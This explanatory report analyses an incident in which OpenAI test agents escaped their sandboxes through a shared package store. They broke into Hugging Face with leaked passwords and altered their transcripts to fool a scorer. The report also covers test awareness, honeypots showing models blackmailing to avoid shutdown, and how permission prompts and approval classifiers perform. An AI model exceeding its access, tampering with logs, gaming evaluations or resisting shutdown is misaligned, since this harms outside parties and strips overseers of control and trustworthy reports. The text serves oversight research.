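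Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in the rebuilt Artifactory. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, appointed owners for shared projects and made rules for vetoing one another's plans. Some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing the test to run experiments for the others.

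Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags. They had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the specified flaw, so they set about deceiving the scorer instead of just submitting the flags. The agents could have passed with the flags alone, because OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

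The agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used the passwords to get into the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

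An analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 joined to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 to help other agents. Many had more than one reason. These figures are rough because an AI classified the reasons and the investigators had little time to check its work. Still, it is unlikely that anyone designing the sandbox in the spring would have predicted that agents would attack another company to satisfy an imaginary examiner, and a boundary that held would have stopped them even if nobody had.

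Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Its post described "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on July 20, when Hugging Face confirmed that passwords OpenAI had found in the agents' files were ones Hugging Face had already replaced. In the meantime, agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

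### Altered transcripts

Because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, many looked for ways to falsify them. Some learned to make the transcript show a different command from the one that ran, or to change the output shown beside a command. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. They could not rule out subtler cases, but they saw none of the intermediate ones they would expect if agents had gone much further. They also found no agent that succeeded in deleting earlier parts of its real transcript.

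OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the changed outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. But OpenAI makes the statement while discussing how the models behaved in training, so it may refer to different runs.

These agents had gained access to the system that ran their commands and returned the results, which is a reason to treat logs from inside a sandbox as untrusted. The agents were more candid in their written reasoning. They showed little interest in disguising it, although a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen it too. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues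 found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so.

### Whether anyone was reading the reasoning

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had focused them on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research work such as training and testing. The alarms of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came from tools that watch networks and computers. Those tools could detect a scan or a crash, but not an agent writing that it was about to do something outside its task.

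OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it had deployed by the time of its technical report would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on July 11, and the alert that started the real investigation came on July 19, so the team would have been alerted about nine days sooner. OpenAI was assessing its own system, after studying the incident and improving its searches for this kind of behaviour, but the estimate is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing.

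An earlier alarm would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On the supervision score that Manheim and Homewood describe, detection on June 27 was good and remediation was close to zero. OpenAI has changed its rules as well as its monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags a concern, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 on-call staff needed a reason to stop the run.

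OpenAI also extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Much of the behaviour seems to have developed during this stage. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI searched old reasoning records from one of the research model's training runs and found that the model had probed forbidden systems more as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents had not become much more common, but the serious ones, such as those sharing data, had increased sharply. Monitoring the training runs might have revealed this behaviour weeks before the test.

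In September, soon after the new arrangements were introduced, OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning of its latest internal model after an agent contacted a chatbot outside its environment. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes the incident in an essay from that month, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, and cites it as a sign that agents are still reaching outside their environments. The pause is also a sign that OpenAI had become more willing to stop a run.

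### Bad walls or an unwatched opening?

On one reading of the incident, OpenAI built the isolation badly and needs to tighten it. Thousands of sandboxes meant to be separate shared a store that any agent could write to. Green harshly criticizes the repair in early July, when staff rebuilt Artifactory without fixing a known kernel flaw that was already weeks old. The limits did work where OpenAI had applied them properly. On July 9, its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got out only by going through Artifactory.

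The number of agents made any weakness far more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A company that tested a few hundred agents would probably see no escapes. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If the agents share a message board, the first to succeed can tell the others how to get out.

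OpenAI's main remedy is to use several independent barriers. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of three such barriers, it has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. But if all three trust the same package service, an agent that takes over that service may get past them all, and the chance is back to 10%. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk work, with one layer of network limits around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster of computers.

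Fixing flaws would not have prevented the original message board, however, because it did not rely on a flaw. Shared storage, one of the channels Lampson described in 1973, can carry messages no matter how well its owner maintains it. OpenAI could have given each run its own store, though this would have been slower and more expensive. In the days after the discovery, it removed Artifactory from the research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. This closes the channel but leaves an agent stuck if it needs a missing library.

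The other interpretation is that isolating the agents without observing them pushed their activity into a channel nobody was watching. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. The first agent to write to Artifactory in May was looking for a way around a blocked connection. When staff tightened the service on July 6, agents were leaving messages in a different part of it within two days, so the repair made the communication harder to find but didn't end it.

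But restriction cannot be the whole cause, because agents with more freedom also misbehaved. In May, some agents that were allowed to access web pages used other people's exposed passwords on Hugging Face and set up relays there to get round their limits. The agents were also watched to some extent. An internal team saw the message board in May and responders identified it in June, but neither group realised what it could lead to.

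The narrow opening helped people understand the incident afterwards, because the agents had few places to talk and most of their conversation ended up in one store. OpenAI estimates that the part of Artifactory the investigators examined held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the service. Agents with free access to the internet could have scattered their messages over many sites that neither OpenAI nor the investigators controlled. The overseers failed to understand the incident as it happened mainly because they did not read the messages in time.

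The two readings therefore lead to compatible advice. A company should make the openings as few and as separate as possible, and watch the remaining ones most closely, because blocked agents will turn to them. If it can do only one for a dangerous test, the incident suggests choosing the stronger boundary. Reading the agents' reasoning might have given OpenAI a day's warning, but removing the shared store would have removed both the agents' message board and their route out.

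That argument assumes the boundary holds. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Ritika Verma (2026) observes that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's breakouts, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. She argues that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a computer with no network connection stays offline whether or not anyone is watching, but it describes a boundary with an undiscovered flaw well. OpenAI's sandboxes had been leaking since May, and for most of that time the company acted as though they were secure.

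In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. He worries that this could also happen outside the laboratory. If personal assistants belonging to different people read the same emails and shared documents, a malicious instruction could spread from one to the next like a computer worm, even if each assistant stayed inside its own sandbox. Stronger sandboxes would do little to prevent this, because the assistants have to read messages to do their job. Someone would have to examine the messages or limit what an assistant may do after reading them.

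### Refusals that hampered the investigators

Restrictions on other AIs hindered the people investigating the attack. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. This was far too much for investigators to read themselves, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. At first, the model's cybersecurity filters got in the way, and OpenAI had to give them a version without the filters, which they describe as crucial to their work. Safety refusals by hosted models also obstructed Hugging Face's own forensic work. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer decides what it will refuse.

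A filter has difficulty telling an investigator's request from an attacker's because both may contain stolen passwords and working attack code, and they differ only in who is asking and why. A model that anyone can download and run can avoid this problem, since no outside company can filter each request. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese open-source model provided a defensive solution after an American model had attacked an American company.

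Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions if OpenAI had left them on during the test. Instead, the attacking agents ran without filters, while the people investigating them had to ask for an exemption. OpenAI could grant one quickly because it owned the model and had invited the investigators in. A company that discovers a break-in at night needs to have arranged such access beforehand.

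According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. He also asked it to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them.

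## Does a restricted test show how an AI behaves outside it?

The OpenAI breach began in a test. Companies test new models under restriction to see any misbehaviour before it does real damage, and they use the results to decide how much access to grant. Before the retailer connects an agent to its live sales database, for example, an engineer might have it repair fifty old failures in a sandbox. If it behaves well every time, she infers that it will behave well with the live database.

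Using a restricted test to predict how a model will behave elsewhere assumes that it behaves the same way in both places. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, describe this as the assumption behind both capability and safety benchmarks. The assumption can fail when a model suspects it is being tested, and a sandbox often gives it good reason to suspect this.

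### How a sandbox gives itself away

No new orders arrive while the agent works on the engineer's copy of the database. The customers' names may be obviously made up, the website's code is missing, and nobody answers if the agent sends the accountants a question. A capable model could infer from these signs that the repair is a test, though they don't prove it. Cutting off the network and replacing real customers with invented ones make the sandbox safer but less like the retailer's real working environment.

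The wording of a test's instructions can make a model look more dangerous. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* traces much of the sabotage by Google's Gemini models to role-playing. When a scenario looked fictional, the model tended to play along, which in a test of misalignment meant acting like a misaligned AI. Removing phrases that hinted at a test, such as "sandboxed environment", reduced the sabotage.

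A model that believes it is in a simulation can also do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

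The malicious-code attempt mentioned earlier came from a similar test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, but in that test AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model also created fake accounts to pressure the software project's maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026).

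In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its belief that nothing was real therefore cannot fully explain the attacks, and may sometimes have been an excuse.

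### A suspicion in 96% of cases

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on pre-release tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

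A test could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test cases, it will misbehave in 5% of the other 40, which is two cases. The test therefore shows a misbehavior rate of 0.2%. If the model never suspects a test in deployment, it will misbehave in 5% of cases there, 25 times the rate measured in the test.

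A lower failure rate is also easier to miss altogether. An evaluator needs to test about 59 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the rate is 5%, but about 1,500 if it is 0.2%.

The result depends heavily on how the model behaves when it suspects a test. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Misbehaviour when the model suspects a test | Rate the test shows | Rate in deployment | Error in the test |
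|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 5% | 25 times too low |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | 5% | About half the true rate |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | None |
| 10% | 9.8% | 5% | About twice the true rate |

We can't tell from AISI's 96% which row applies to Mythos 5.2, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on the thought. Similarly, an employee who wonders whether an odd email is part of a company phishing drill may still handle it exactly as she would a real one. In the document that sets out its models' intended character, Anthropic allows Claude to point out that it may be in a test but asks it to behave as if the consequences could be real (quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

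Anthropic has tried to measure when the thought of being tested affects a model's behaviour. In its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how closely the model's internal signs of test awareness are connected to what it did. The judge connected these signs to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The audits and AISI's test used different scenarios, so the 43% is not a share of the 96%. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of test awareness's effect on behaviour. Without those estimates, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

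### Better training or test awareness?

Test awareness can also make a new model look better behaved than the one before it. In a hypothetical example, a company tests two models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The older model goes outside it in 40% of scenarios and the newer one in 3%.

That would be a large improvement if it carried over to ordinary use. But the newer model may simply have recognised more of the scenarios as tests.

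Test awareness could account for the whole drop from 40% to 3% if the older model never suspected a test, and the newer one differed only in that it sometimes did and then always stayed inside the sandbox. The newer model would have to suspect a test in 92.5% of scenarios, because it would go outside in 40% of the other 7.5%, which is 3% of the total. These assumptions are extreme, but AISI's 96% shows that suspicion can be that common.

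According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing how strongly a model suspects it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains, adjusting the model's internal activity during a test made it behave as it did with real users. This shows that the technique can work, but a model that learned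 to behave differently during tests through ordinary training, rather than by the researchers' design, might be harder to correct.

Heidari and colleagues looked for the same kind of internal signal in six open models that nobody had trained to have it. They used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity across the pairs, then used that average to score new prompts by how closely the activity they produced matched one side or the other. In every model, the score at the best layer ranked a random test prompt and a random user prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

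At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no suspicion of being tested, and the internal score barely predicted which answers did. Strengthening the internal signal did make models more likely to mention a test. But the score may partly reflect differences in format, because the test prompts came from published benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations.

An evaluator could correct the measured rate by discarding the cases in which the model suspected a test, but only if those cases can be identified. With the 1,000 test cases described above, discarding them would leave 40, which would on average show the true rate of 5%. If models often suspect a test without writing it down, the evaluator cannot tell which 40 to keep.

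Other experiments tell the model that it is being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) gave OpenAI agents long tasks that included a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and compared their decisions with similar ones from real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation changed their success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between testing and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

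peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a stronger effect in a model that is the same as Mythos 5.2 apart from its safeguards. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line at the start, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line cut the cheating of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

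These results may be compatible. OpenAI's models hardly reacted to being told they were in a test, but peralice's line also revealed what the test measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that this was what mattered. The models also differed, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. Yet on a set of purpose-built traps, it cheated only about a third as often. The traps alone would have made it look much more honest than it was.

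*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they state that they are in a test. A company needs to measure the effect of test awareness separately for each new model. The result that peralice set out to check was only four days old, but it was already out of date because it came from before Fable 5.2's release.

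### Tests closer to real use

One response is to make tests more realistic. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of a model at work inside an AI company. AISI built a tool that imitates real deployment settings, because models may recognise a less convincing test and change their behaviour. The retailer could do something similar by recreating its own past failures with the original script, the error log and the database as it stood that night.

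Making a test more realistic can make it harder to contain. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it had given agents internet access in its hacking tests because an attacker would have it. After agents used that access against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests before resuming most of them. These changes make the tests safer, but an agent with less internet access has one more reason to suspect that it is being tested.

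Companies can avoid the problem of imitation by studying real use. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and that the model took them to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. This is direct evidence about deployment, but the rate covers only the actions that the monitors detected. A small rate can also still mean many cases, since 0.01% of 100 million completions would be 10,000. Ordinary use may also give the model very few chances to do serious harm.

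The engineer can also widen the agent's access gradually. She could let it read the live database, then write to one table that she backs up every hour, and only later change the website's code. At each stage, she has to infer less than if she gave it full access at once. Some harmful options will appear only at the last stage, and earlier good behaviour does not show how the agent will respond to them, so she should keep the backups.

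Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for testing models earlier. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo lists evaluation awareness among the reasons this is inadequate, and wants evaluators to work inside the company during development, with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is trying to become such an evaluator. Still, the training records described earlier show that OpenAI's research model was probing forbidden systems well before the breach, and a test of the finished model would have come too late.

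The contained test is still useful. If the agent in the illustrative example misbehaves twice in 1,000 cases, the engineer can study two real failures that damaged only copies. Without the sandbox, she would learn of such failures when the accountants reported them. She should treat the 0.2% as a rate for that sandbox and keep the agent's access narrow until she has better evidence.

### What can a honeypot prove?

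Real use seldom gives a model an obvious chance to do something terrible, so researchers stage scenarios that do, which AISI calls honeypots. For example, a model might find an unguarded password or learn that someone plans to replace it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence. The answer affects how far a company can rely on today's alignment tests when deciding whether to release a model.

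*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works towards aims its overseers do not share, with the attempts to teach apes language that began in the 1960s. In one of these, Allen and Beatrix Gardner tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. The comparison is a warning about method. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the complaint that many scheming tests "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and proper controls. A single transcript of an agent hiding that it deleted rows of data cannot show how often this happens or whether one phrase in the instructions caused it.

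*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in staged honeypot scenarios. Earlier work by the same researchers found models that would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A developer who knows that a model can do this has something specific to look for and train against, even if the scenario was contrived.

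The two sides disagree most about a model that misbehaves while believing the scenario is fake. A critic can call that role-play, and the Gemini results support this reading in some cases. But Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway. The July incident is a good reason to agree, because Mythos 5 argued that its targets were simulated when they were real people. An agent that attacks whenever it can convince itself the scenario is fake is dangerous in deployment, even if it has no malice.

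Musheno takes a position between the two in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Staged tests have shown models hiding abilities, weakening oversight and resisting correction. Musheno thinks these results make deceptive behaviour an urgent problem to address before agents get more autonomy, though they do not show that released models are malicious.

Good behaviour in a honeypot is harder to interpret, because the transcript looks equally clean whether the model resisted the temptation or recognised the trap. Taylor, who led AISI's report on the future of oversight, warns that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

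Controls would help with both problems. Researchers can rerun the scenario without the temptation, to see whether the model was responding to it, and with a different stated purpose, to see whether the model was behaving for the examiner. A clean result deserves more weight if the model behaves the same way when the stated purpose changes. Fable 5.2's behaviour changed on the one trap where peralice tried this.

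## Do permission prompts keep people in charge of an AI agent?

Tests can't establish in advance how an agent will behave once it has live access, so many companies have it ask permission before doing anything risky on real systems. An engineer can then refuse a request to clear the accounting tables, for example. But permission prompts keep her in charge only if she reads them and can tell from them what will happen if she approves.

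### Four ways to grant permission

| Method | Who decides, and when | In the repair job |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | A person, once, in advance | The agent may read any log file without asking |
| Prompt | A person, at each action | The engineer approves or refuses a command on the sales database |
| Plan approval | A person, before the work starts | She reads that the agent means to correct the website's code and rerun the job, and agrees |
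| Automated approval | Another AI model, at each action | The model lets the agent restart the job but stops it from clearing the accounting tables |

Most products combine permission prompts with fixed limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could originally read files freely but had to ask before changing one or running most commands. Anthropic then added a sandbox, so the agent could work inside fixed limits without asking and had to ask only before going beyond them.

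In August 2026, Anthropic made automated approval, which it calls auto mode, the default for most Claude Code subscribers, and in October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. Claude can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged.

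The classifier compares the action with what the user asked for. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

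### What a stream of requests does to attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. If the reviewer has half an hour a day for approvals, she can spend six minutes on each request in the first case and 3.6 seconds in the second. Stricter prompting shows her more of the agent's actions but leaves her less time to review each one.

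According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they approve without thinking, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. They seem to exercise more judgement when a request describes the whole task, although rejecting a plan may only mean the user preferred another design.

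Approval fatigue also seems to affect people who review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed reviewers of code changes written by agents. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes had not become smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so general leniency cannot explain the increase. Some of the increase could still be justified if reviewers had learned which changes to trust.

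Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were very broad, such as letting the agent run any Python script. 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

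*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "repair.py" doesn't show what the script contains.

### The planted command

Anthropic's August announcement includes an experiment on how well people catch dangerous requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also tested its classifier on the same commands.

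The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports those totals and how many times the two disagreed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding them as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

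They also got worse over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Suppose a company prompts for every action and its staff catch 5% of the dangerous commands. If it prompted only for the actions it considered riskiest, and its staff stayed alert enough to catch 17% of the dangerous commands they saw, it would catch more overall as long as those prompts covered at least about 30% of the dangerous commands. Prompting less often could therefore catch more dangerous commands, though most would still get through.

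Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and an engineer protecting her employer's accounts might read more carefully. Each session had one planted command, so the study measures how people respond to a rare danger after a run of harmless requests. This setup is realistic, but the result may not apply to someone who expects trouble. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random points, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers who had few prompts and those who had many. These weaknesses probably don't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate for people in general.

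The clearly dangerous commands probably flattered the classifier, too, because many real mistakes look reasonable.

### How automated approval performs elsewhere

Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

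In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but inferred consent that the user had not given. For example, a classifier might wrongly treat an engineer's request to "get the nightly job running again" as agreement to lose a week of the accountants' corrections.

The 17% miss rate partly reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more risk for fewer interruptions, much as users do when they click through prompts. The cautious first pass alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. Anthropic cautions that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to review such changes themselves.

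Auto mode also did better in real sessions, though the comparison is weak. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the flagging worked differently in the two modes.

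Apollo Research, one of two outside testers Anthropic brought in, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

The second tester, Trajectory Labs, studied prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. The same tests give better evidence for automated review in OpenAI's Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when an automated reviewer checked its actions.

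### Rules that people write for themselves

Users could instead decide some permissions in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

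One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The first group blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, the second 53.9%, and the group with its own rules only about 40%. Members of this last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that came up. Yan's data do not show why they were so lenient, and some of them joined later without random assignment. All three groups felt highly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether people block what they should.

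People did much better in this experiment than Anthropic's testers did, even though the excess actions were less alarming. The short session and plain-language requests probably helped, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. The second group's results also show a limit of automated review. The AI reviewer sent all seven excess actions to people, who still approved them 46% of the time.

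Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents tended either to prompt constantly or to rely on an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In one case, the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval" but created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred the researchers' consent. They concluded that such products can make users feel in control while reducing the control they actually have.

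### Least privilege when permissions combine

Least privilege should reduce the number of prompts, because an agent without access to the accounting tables has no reason to ask whether it may clear them. The rule works best when somebody knows in advance what access a task needs, which is easy for a program that copies orders every night. An agent looking for an unknown fault may need the log first, then the database, and then the website's code. The rule achieves little if the engineer grants all of this access at the start, and she has to keep answering prompts if she grants it piece by piece.

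Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together, such as permission to read customers' names and permission to contact outside websites. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect, so reviewers don't have to work it out from a chronological log.

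An agent can also act through another agent. Suppose the repair agent cannot install anything on the live accounting system but writes test reports for a release agent that can. It can get its script installed by writing a favourable report. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this kind of arrangement decision manipulation and argues that companies should limit what agents can bring about through one another as well as what each may do directly.

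To find such routes, Parisel draws a company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top and its divisions and departments below. The distance between two systems is

F × 2^−(2D+1)

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. Take two systems with F = 1.75. If they belong to the same department at depth 2, the distance is 1.75/32, or about 0.05. If they have only the company in common, D is 0 and the distance is 0.875.

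Parisel's method links two agents if their permissions span at least a distance the company has set and either one can write something the other reads or the two can exchange messages. Each agent's "effective autonomy" covers everything it and any agent it can influence through those links may do. The company then caps the distance between any two of those actions, approves every link explicitly, and rules out combinations such as the test-report arrangement.

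The method can reveal dangers that reviewing permissions one at a time would miss. But the sensitivity scores and thresholds are matters of judgement, and the method counts every possible route, whether or not an agent could use it. A company with many connected agents might get a long list of warnings and start approving links without reading them. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company.

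A simpler version of the problem affects Anthropic's classifier. When one agent delegates to another, the second receives the instructions as though the user had written them, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs one check when the first agent hands over the work and another when the results come back.

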